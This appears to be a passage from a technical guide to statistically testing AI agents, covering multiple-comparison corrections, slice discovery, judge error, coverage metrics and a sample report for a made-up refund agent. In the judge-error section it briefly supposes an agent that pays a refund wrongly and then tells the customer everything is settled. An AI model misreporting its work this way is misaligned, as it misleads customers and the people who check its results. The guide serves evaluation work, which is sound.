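Testers often start from a table of success rates by group rather than from a single failure. Suppose there are 100 groups, each gets 20 runs, and the agent's true success rate is 90% in every one. For each cutoff, the next table shows how often chance alone produces a weak-looking group. The last column shows how often that cutoff would catch a group whose true success rate is 70%.

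| Successes in 20 runs | Chance for one group at 90% | Chance that at least one of 100 such groups does this badly | Chance for a group at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 4.3% | 99% | 76% |
| 14 or fewer | 1.1% | 68% | 58% |
| 13 or fewer | 0.24% | 21% | 39% |
| 12 or fewer | 0.04% | 4% | 23% |

A group with 14 successes has a success rate 20 percentage points below the average, but more than two thirds of tests like this one would contain such a group by chance, even if no group were weak.

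The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of groups. With 100 groups and a level of 5%, a group is flagged only if its p-value is at most 0.05%, which here means 12 or fewer successes. This keeps false alarms rare but misses 77% of groups with a true success rate of 70%, though it still catches about 98% of groups with a true rate of 40%.

Holm's method gains a little power by relaxing the requirement after each group that passes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the groups it reports to a level q, which the tester chooses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q · r/100, and reports the first r groups. Suppose the five weakest groups have 12,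 12, 13, 13 and 14 successes. Holm's method reports the first two, while Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 10% reports the first four.

The tester has to correct for every group they looked at. For the refund agent, 18 single levels and 134 pairs of levels make 152 overlapping groups. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the same rule to comparisons between models, correcting across all of them, including those the user might not have reported. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of image editing, takes the simpler approach of treating its ranking of 19 small subtypes as exploratory and basing its claims on five larger categories.

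Corrections can't make up for a group that is too small. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examined a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items in an unidentified language and 4 of 46 in English. The gap was 8 percentage points, but one fewer mistake among the 12 items would have erased it. In simulations, the test had about an 11% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

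A better way to regain power is to find suspect groups with one set of runs and confirm them with another. Giving each of the five weakest groups 40 new runs adds only 200 runs to the original 2,000, and the correction now covers five groups instead of 100. The tester confirms a group if it succeeds in 30 or fewer of its new runs. A group whose true success rate is 70% meets this criterion 80% of the time, provided it was among the five. The chance of confirming one or more groups whose true rate is 90% is at most about 2.5%.

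New runs also correct the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst result. If a group with 14 successes in 20 has a true rate of 90%, it will average 18 in the next 20. When new runs are unavailable, the tester can estimate the exaggeration by shrinkage, which pulls each group toward the overall rate:

adjusted rate = (successes + k · overall rate) / (runs + k).

The constant k should be large if the groups' true success rates differ little. With 20 runs per group, chance alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. If their standard deviation is 8.3 points, that of the true rates is about 5, because the variances from chance and from true differences add. That makes k = 0.9 · 0.1/0.05² − 1 = 35, and the group with 14 successes gets an adjusted rate of 83%. A group with two successes in four runs gets 86%, so it ranks as less suspect than the larger group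 even though its raw rate is lower, at 50%.

Shrinkage can also hide a severe weakness. It would raise the estimated success rate of a gift-card group with 8 successes in 20 runs from 40% to 72%, because the formula assumes that groups vary smoothly around the average. The shrunken estimates are useful for deciding which groups to retest, but the results of the new runs should replace them.

### Searching for groups without recorded factors

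So far the tester has known how to group the runs. Slice discovery, as it is often called, searches for groups automatically. According to *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025), early methods such as SliceFinder relied on recorded attributes, like the method of payment, so they could miss groups defined by anything else.

Later methods used embeddings and other learned representations instead. Domino (2022), as described in *CB-SLICE* by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), does this for image classifiers. It places each image in a space shared by pictures and text, groups similar images that are misclassified in similar ways, and retrieves a phrase that matches each group. Konforti and colleagues object that the phrase comes from a separate model, so it may not describe what misled the classifier. Their method avoids this, but it works only for classifiers that first predict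 concepts a person can understand. *FailureAtlas* (2025) adds that searching a fixed dataset can't easily isolate the factor behind a failure, so it generates new prompts. Giving gift-card requests a twin serves the same purpose.

A tester can show a language model all the failed cases and ask what they have in common. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares this with a method that also supplies the successes. Including the successes makes sense because if 80% of all test customers are impatient, about 80% of those in failed runs will be too, even if impatience has no effect.

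Tjuatja and Neubig's tool, BehaviorBox, finds kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. It describes each word by its context and the probabilities the two models gave it, then breaks these descriptions into as many as 3,000 features, which it uses to group the words. It found, for example, that larger versions of two older models were better at predicting archaic spelling. But because the probabilities help form the groups, the groups partly reflect the differences they are meant to reveal. The tool also measures those differences on the same text, so its findings still need to be tested on new text.

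People can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program chose online comments for an annotator to label as inside or outside a group. For the group of comments that readers disagreed with, using 250 of about 12,500 labels gave 85.8% accuracy. Groups with characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about Christians, were generally easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions. The experiment used groups people had already defined, so it doesn't show how well the method finds unknown ones. Also, few people who test agents will have hundreds of failures to label.

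### An audit with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested how many such patterns survive a strict check. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test results into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, it calculates the gap in error rates between examples with and without each property.

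To see how large a gap chance can produce, JANUS makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the examples. A decoy has the same number of yes labels as the real property but no connection to the errors. For any cutoff, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

(L/K) · D/R,

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys with gaps at least as large as the cutoff. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, a cutoff that 6 properties and 8 decoys pass gives (10/200) · 8/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest cutoff that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the holdout set.

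The researchers first tried JANUS on 160 questions they had designed to contain a known weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5, now an old model, had to find a code in a set of linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when the code was three lookups away and 7.5% when it was one lookup away. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of the known weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables.

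The method confirmed no failing regions in samples from two public benchmarks, using 7 properties on 150 MuSiQue questions and 41 on 115 LongBench v2 questions. SliceLine, an automatic search over recorded properties, had found groups with error rates of up to 57% in the MuSiQue sample and 93% in the LongBench v2 sample. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one stood out from the decoys, and its 36-point gap shrank to 5 points in the holdout set.

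Decoys were no better than standard statistics, so the holdout check is the part of JANUS most worth copying. With the same holdout check, the Benjamini–Hochberg method confirmed the same six patterns as JANUS and, like JANUS, confirmed none on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 2.6% to 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using more decoys reduced these false confirmations.

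The empty results also don't show that the model's errors on the benchmarks were random. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and a gap had to reach about 36 to 47 points to have an 80% chance of being confirmed. A region as weak as the gift-card refunds would have a large enough gap, but at 5% of traffic it would have only about four runs in a discovery set of 80. Someone testing a live policy can avoid this problem by running new tests inside the suspected region, which isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

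### When the judge creates or hides a region

New runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake on them. Let p be the true success rate in a group, m the share of successes that the judge rejects and f the share of failures that it accepts. Then

judged success rate = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f.

If m and f are the same everywhere, the judge shrinks the gap between two groups by a factor of 1 − m − f. If they differ between groups, it can create a gap or hide one:

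| Group | True success rate | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Judged success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English requests | 80% | 2% | 10% | 80% |
| Japanese requests | 80% | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| Ordinary requests | 98% | 2% | 10% | 96% |
| Gift-card refunds | 40% | 2% | 90% | 93% |

The results in the first two rows could come from a judge that reads Japanese poorly. The result in the last row could come from an agent that puts the whole refund on the customer's card and then says everything is settled. A judge that reads only the conversation would accept this, but a check of the database would reveal the error.

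*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured such differences using questions about things that don't exist. An automatic scorer marked whether six models made unsupported claims after different kinds of prompts. Its marks matched those of a second language model on 92% of 288 responses, but the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the kind of prompt. Part of that range could be chance, because there were few responses for each kind. On 300 matched cases, one kind of pressure raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer's marks, but by 2.3 points according to the second model's, and the true value of that smaller rise could be zero.

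Judges of agents can distort results in either direction, so a tester can't assume which way the error goes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code changes by 35 agents on 250 programming tasks whose outcomes were known from software tests. The judges accepted failed changes more often on tasks that no other agent had solved than on tasks that all the others had solved, by an estimated 38 to 48 points, which would have hidden part of the agents' weakness on the hardest tasks. On tasks for web agents, judges instead accepted fewer of the failures on tasks that no other agent had solved (12.4%) than on the rest (23% to 26%).

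If m and f are known for a group, the tester can solve the formula for p, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for a single success rate:

p = (judged success rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the Japanese requests, this gives the correct 80%. But with the values of m and f from the English requests, it gives 64%, which is further from the truth than the judged 66%. Li found the same problem when correcting a new agent version's results with error rates measured on the old version. The average error in comparisons between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

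Asking a second language model to judge the runs is also weak confirmation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a specialized judging model had confidently got wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, when 121 were expected.

People should therefore check some of the runs inside and outside the suspected region. The 20 gift-card pairs make only 40 conversations, so a person can compare every one with the database. Small samples are less useful for correcting a larger set of judged results. When Crayton checked 48 responses per prompt, the corrected difference between two prompts was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

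### A better policy with harder failures

The judge's error rate can also change when the policy does. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. A fixed vision-language model judged each attempt from one picture, taken by a low camera in front of the tray. The simulator recorded the true result, and the researchers trained the policy only on attempts that had really succeeded, so the judge's mistakes couldn't affect training. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

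They looked closely at "hovers", in which the arm still holds the cube above the tray floor:

| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that end in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained policy left fewer undetected failures in total, but the judge missed a larger share of its failures. This is probably because training raised the share of hovers in which the cube was below the rim of the tray from 31% to 53%, and the rim can hide the gap beneath a cube at that height. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

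The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. The main result comes from one task, one judge and one camera position, and only 175 hovers remained during training. The policy chose settings for a scripted controller. Successful and failed attempts shared a height setting, so learning to release the cube lower also lowered the hovers. Refitting the policy to all attempts, including failures, had already raised the share of accepted hovers to 41%.

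The judge detects hovers in about 0.9% of the trained policy's attempts. A tester who assumed that it still missed 31% of them would estimate the true rate at 1.3%, which is about a quarter too low. Manual checks should therefore include failures of the new version, especially ones that look almost like successes.

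## Measuring and reporting what a test suite covered

A tester who has confirmed one failing region still doesn't know how the policy behaves in the parts of the input space that no test reached. Coverage measures indicate how large those parts are. Each measure is the number of things the tests tried divided by the number they could have tried, so it depends on what the tester decides to count.

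### Levels and combinations

The four refund-agent factors in the nine-test covering array have 12 levels, 54 pairs of levels, 108 triples and 81 full combinations. Level coverage is the share of levels that appear in at least one test. Combinatorial coverage, as NIST calls it, is the same share for combinations of t levels:

coverage = t-way combinations in the tests / all possible t-way combinations.

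Combinations that a constraint rules out don't count. The table applies both measures to four small suites.

| Suite | Levels | Pairs | Triples | All four factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tests that share no levels | 100% | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| First 6 tests of the nine-test covering array | 92% | 67% | 22% | 7% |
| All 9 tests of the array | 100% | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| 27 tests with every combination of tone, identity and amount, but tools always working | 83% | 67% | 50% | 33% |

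Three tests are enough for full level coverage, the same weakness as in the stunt-driving controller's coverage index.

The 27-test suite has the highest coverage of triples, but none of its tests includes a lost confirmation, which could lead the agent to pay twice. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* describes a measure that reveals such gaps by calculating coverage separately for each set of factors. In this suite, pair coverage is 100% for the three pairs of factors without the tool condition and 33% for the three with it. A tester should report the lowest of these figures next to the overall one.

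The same paper defines diversity as the number of different combinations in a suite divided by the maximum number that a suite of that size could contain. For pairs, the first three suites score 100% and the 27-test suite scores 22%, because it repeats most of its pairs. Those repeats are mostly wasted on a conventional program, but they help to estimate p(x) for a random policy.

Combinatorial coverage ignores repeats and counts a combination after a single run, which a random policy may pass by chance. A stricter version could count a combination only after five runs. The nine-test array would then have no pair coverage after one run of the whole array and full pair coverage after five.

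### Tools, paths and states

Input coverage doesn't measure what the agent did with the inputs. In AgentAssay, Bhardwaj adds measures based mainly on the run logs. The table gives made-up values for the refund agent.

| Measure | Calculation | Example | What a high value can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used / tools available | 4/5 = 0.80 | Calls with the wrong amount or at the wrong time |
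| Paths | Different sequences of actions and tool calls / estimated total | 8/12 = 0.67 | Wrong decisions within a familiar sequence |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), for s different states | 1 − e^(−20/20) = 0.63 | Differences that the definition of a state ignores |
| Boundaries | Limits of tool inputs tested / all such limits | 3/6 = 0.50 | Mistakes at the company's $100 limit, if the payment tool accepts more |
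| Models | Language models tested / models the agent should support | 1/1 = 1.00 | Everything about the inputs |

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If the tester has seen d different paths, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimate is d + f₁²/(2f₂). With eight paths, four seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is 8 + 16/4 = 12, so path coverage is 8/12, or 67%. If the next run follows a ninth path, the estimate rises to 15.25 and path coverage falls to 59%, although the suite has tested more. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can drop temporarily in this way.

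A state describes where the agent is in its work, for example "identity confirmed, refund not yet issued". The constant λ is the number of different states the tester expects. A suite that visits λ different states scores only 63%, and one that visits three times as many scores 95%. The tester has to estimate λ from earlier tests, and changing the estimate changes the score even if the suite visits the same states.

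The overall score is the geometric mean of the five measures, here (0.80 · 0.67 · 0.63 · 0.50 · 1.00)^(1/5) = 0.70. Bhardwaj chose this mean because neglecting any one measure lowers the score, and a single zero makes it zero. But a score of 0.70 doesn't correspond to a particular probability of finding a failure, and one trivial call to the fifth tool would raise it to 0.73. Model coverage also doesn't belong in a report on one agent, because changing the language model produces a different policy.

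### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Bhardwaj proposes that suites with higher coverage find more faults and says that experiments support this. For those experiments, Bhardwaj reports text length, cost and response times but does not compare coverage with faults found. In a later experiment, the agents passed every test, so it could not show whether suites with higher coverage find more faults.

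Neuron coverage, studied since 2017, is the share of a neural network's units that respond strongly to at least one test input. Later experiments raised neuron coverage without detecting more faults, although researchers had borrowed the idea from code coverage expecting it to expose more errors. One likely reason the extra coverage didn't help is that a unit has no separate task that a test can check, and unrealistic images can activate many units. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, review 89 papers on this and related measures and still list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

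The evidence for ordinary software is better. The study of combinatorial metrics compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that combinatorial coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and detect more faults anyway, so testers choosing between suites should compare ones of equal size.

Code coverage is also informative about an agent's conventional code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harness, the software that surrounds the language model and runs its tools, in ten open-source agents. They inserted small faults into the code that handles the model's output and ran the developers' own tests. On average, the tests executed 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the faults. For about another quarter of the faults, the tests executed the faulty code but still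 passed.

Among the agents, test suites with higher line coverage almost always caught more faults. RD-Agent's tests covered 5% of the lines and caught 4% of the faults, while Kimi Code's covered 93% and caught 71%. This is partly unavoidable, since a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs. But raising coverage also helped find real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for lines the existing tests miss. It raised average line coverage by 26 percentage points, and its tests exposed 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

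The link between coverage and finding failures is weaker when the failures come from a learned model's decisions. In M3-Test, the pairwise arrays contained all 121 pairs of factor levels. The 25 tests at the greatest strengths contained only 46 of those pairs (38%), yet they found more of the affected questions than the arrays did on all four models.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 16 applications in which several language-model agents work together. Its tool reads an application's code, uses a language model to list what each agent might do, and varies the agents' settings to reach behaviours that earlier runs didn't reach. It reached 91.4% of the listed behaviours, only slightly more than the 90.1% of the best competing tool, but it found 61 failures to the other tool's six.

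The competing tools could detect only crashes, while FLARE compared each log with what the agents were supposed to do. In one failure, an agent told to analyze property listings in Rome analyzed listings in Milan instead. When Hui and colleagues replaced FLARE's language model, GPT-4.1, with Gemini 3 Pro, behaviour coverage fell to 81.6% and the number of failures rose to 72. The new model may have listed different behaviours, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but finding more failures didn't require higher coverage.

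Low coverage is therefore easier to interpret than high coverage. If no test includes a lost reply, the suite doesn't show how the agent handles one. But even with full pair coverage, the agent may fail in some region of the input space.

### Coverage and residual failure

A tester can calculate combinatorial coverage before running any tests because it depends only on the inputs. Measuring residual failure requires results from tests outside the suite. Wan and Wang had to run all 400 joint tests to find that 11% to 14% of the Qwen questions that passed 25 tests failed at least one other test.

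Someone testing an agent would have to use a smaller reference set. Suppose 60 customer orders pass all 16 tests of an array, and the tester then tries each order in 20 more combinations. At $0.55 per run, these 1,200 runs cost $660. If six orders fail at least once, the residual failure for this reference set is 10%. A larger set that includes the same runs would give 10% or more.

Random results make such a figure hard to interpret. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every input has a 33% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs, so about 20 of the 60 orders would fail even if the agent had no weak region. The tester should rerun the failures and count an order as failed only if the agent fails repeatedly on one of its combinations.

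### Gaps in existing agent tests

*REGATTA* (Luong and Sanyal, 2026) measured how much of a fixed checklist language models cover when they write tests. The checklist has 25 requirements for each of five settings: financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Three models wrote 180 suites of 30 scenarios each. For each requirement, a language model then judged whether at least one scenario in a suite tested it.

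The average requirement appeared in 34% of the suites for its setting. Each of the five most frequently covered requirements appeared in more than 90% of suites, but 22 of the 125 requirements appeared in none. The suites concentrated on money laundering and privacy and neglected duties such as telling borrowers the annual interest rate. For American financial technology, 36 suites with 1,080 scenarios in total all missed the same 12 of 25 requirements. More scenarios from the same generators would probably miss them too, so someone has to compare the suite with the rules and request the missing tests. A financial expert checked 25 of the judge's "not covered" verdicts and agreed with all of them.

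A scenario can mention a rule without revealing whether the agent breaks it. Luong and Sanyal planted 25 faults in an agent's instructions, five in each setting. A judge predicted from the scenarios which faults each suite would expose, and the researchers then ran the scenarios to check. Of the suites by Claude Sonnet 4, the judge expected 67% to expose a weakness to manipulation, but only 20% did. It expected 20% to expose faulty calculations, but 38% did, because the errors also appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

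In a later test on American insurance, two runs of the same suites agreed on 92% of suite-fault pairs, but the predictions agreed with the results on only 54%, about what chance would produce. Coverage judged from the text of a test is therefore weak evidence that the test works. The experiment didn't include an agent without planted faults, so some of the exposed failures may have been ordinary mistakes.

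Luong and Sanyal audited the checklist's legal sources and found that 24 of the 125 requirements misstated the rule in force. A suite with 100% coverage of the checklist would therefore test for some wrong answers.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for gaps in three published safety benchmarks with a tool called SafeAudit. It works in two stages:

1. A language model lists sequences of tool calls that ordinary requests could lead to and considers how each might end in harm, for example because the agent guesses between two matching records. It then writes 500 test cases for each environment.
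2. Another step turns the benchmark's own cases into short safety rules. SafeAudit adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drops each new case as soon as the agent handles it safely. The cases that are still unsafe at the end count as uncovered by the benchmark.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the uncovered share ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across 12 environments. Chen and colleagues summarize this share as more than 20%, but it was below 20% for all three agents in the main experiment in the four environments from the AgentHarm benchmark. With GPT-5, the share was 6.6% to 13.4% in five environments, though all of these models are now old.

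The uncovered share depends on the agent and on how the test cases are written, so it doesn't measure the share of dangerous situations that a benchmark misses. A more capable agent can apply a rule to situations that the rule doesn't mention, which makes the same benchmark look more complete. In the email environment, asking a model directly for unsafe cases gave an uncovered share of 31.8%, compared with 56.4% for SafeAudit. The safety judge was right about 91.5% of the time in an earlier check, so its errors could account for much of GPT-5's uncovered share.

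Chance can also hide gaps, because a case is kept only if the agent behaves unsafely in all ten independent checks. An agent that still behaves unsafely in a case 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of doing so in all ten. The results are best read as a list of situations to add to a benchmark.

### Results by region

Coverage describes the tests, and a reader also needs the results. A table of regions with an interval for each is the simplest alternative to a single average. For n runs with an observed success rate p̂, Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval:

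(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 20 successes in 50 runs, it gives 27.6% to 53.8%. Bhardwaj also compares the interval with a required success rate. A region passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a requirement of 90%, 49 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive because the interval starts at 89.5%.

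The report can also name the region with the lowest success rate among those with a minimum number of runs, such as 20. Without a minimum, this would often be a region with only three runs that happened to fail. The tester should set the minimum in advance, confirm the region's low success rate with new runs, and list the regions with too few runs, since one of them may be worse.

Reliability coverage summarizes the whole input space without requiring the tester to define regions. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, define it as

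C(τ) = the share of inputs with p(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is a required success probability and each input counts according to its share of use. The area under the curve of C(τ) from 0 to 1 equals the average success rate. The support agent that succeeds on 98% of everything but gift-card refunds has a C(0.9) of 95%, and the evenly reliable agent with the same 95.1% average has 100%. At τ = 0.97, the first agent still has 95% and the second has none.

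The tester has to estimate p(x) from repeated runs, which biases the estimate of C(τ). With five runs per input, the measured success rate is at least 90% only if all five runs succeed. This happens on 0.951⁵ = 78% of inputs for the evenly reliable agent and 86% for the agent with the failing region. Both estimates are too low, and they rank the agents in the wrong order. Estimates can also be too high. At τ = 0.97, the evenly reliable agent's true coverage is zero, but five runs per input still give an estimate of 78%, and twenty runs reduce it only to 37%.

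Cakiroglu and colleagues measured a related bias in five vision-language models that differed only in their random training seed. Choosing the best model for each of 240 geometry problems appeared to raise C(0.10) by 11.3 percentage points over the best single model. When they randomly reassigned each problem's right and wrong answers among the models, the same choice still produced an average gain of 9.6 points, so most of the apparent gain could have come from picking lucky results. When they chose models using half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gain was only 2.0 points.

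A tester who reports C(τ) should state the number of runs per input. Twenty runs on each of 100 inputs cost about $1,100 for support conversations but about $97,000 for long technical tasks, so a table of regions is usually more practical for long tasks.

### A model report for the refund agent

The following report uses made-up results. The tester drew 50 real requests at random from each request type and ran each request once.

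| Region | Share of use | Successes | 95% interval | Requirement of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns paid by card | 45% | 49 of 50 | 89.5% to 99.6% | inconclusive |
| Returns paid partly with a gift card | 5% | 20 of 50 | 27.6% to 53.8% | fail |
| Exchanges | 20% | 48 of 50 | 86.5% to 98.9% | inconclusive |
| Cancellations | 30% | 50 of 50 | 92.9% to 100% | pass |

The rest of the report describes how the tester got these results and what the tests left out:

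| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact version of the model, instructions and tools; dates of the runs |
| Factors | Request type, tone, identity evidence, amount, tool condition and language, with 648 combinations |
| Exclusions | No combination of these levels; languages other than English and Japanese; designed tests of exchanges and cancellations for gift-card orders |
| Success | The database matches the correct outcome and the customer received the necessary information |
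| Design | 200 random requests; five shuffled 16-test arrays, one run per test; 12 double-payment tests and 8 tests on the two sides of four rules, five runs each |
| Weighted average | 95.3%, with a 95% interval of 92.7% to 97.9%, from the random requests only |
| Worst supported region | Gift-card returns; in 20 new pairs, the agent succeeded on 8 gift-card requests and 19 otherwise identical card requests |
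| Coverage | At least five runs for each of the 134 pairs of levels |
| Untested | More than 500 combinations had no designed test, including every exchange of exactly $100 with another customer's identity |

The interval for the average uses the half-success correction described earlier, so the perfect record on cancellations doesn't count as certainty.

The list of untested combinations is more useful to a buyer than a coverage percentage. A shop whose customers often cancel gift-card orders can see from the list that the report hardly applies to such cancellations, and can run the missing tests itself. Readers can also use each combination's share of use to recompute the average for their own mix of requests.
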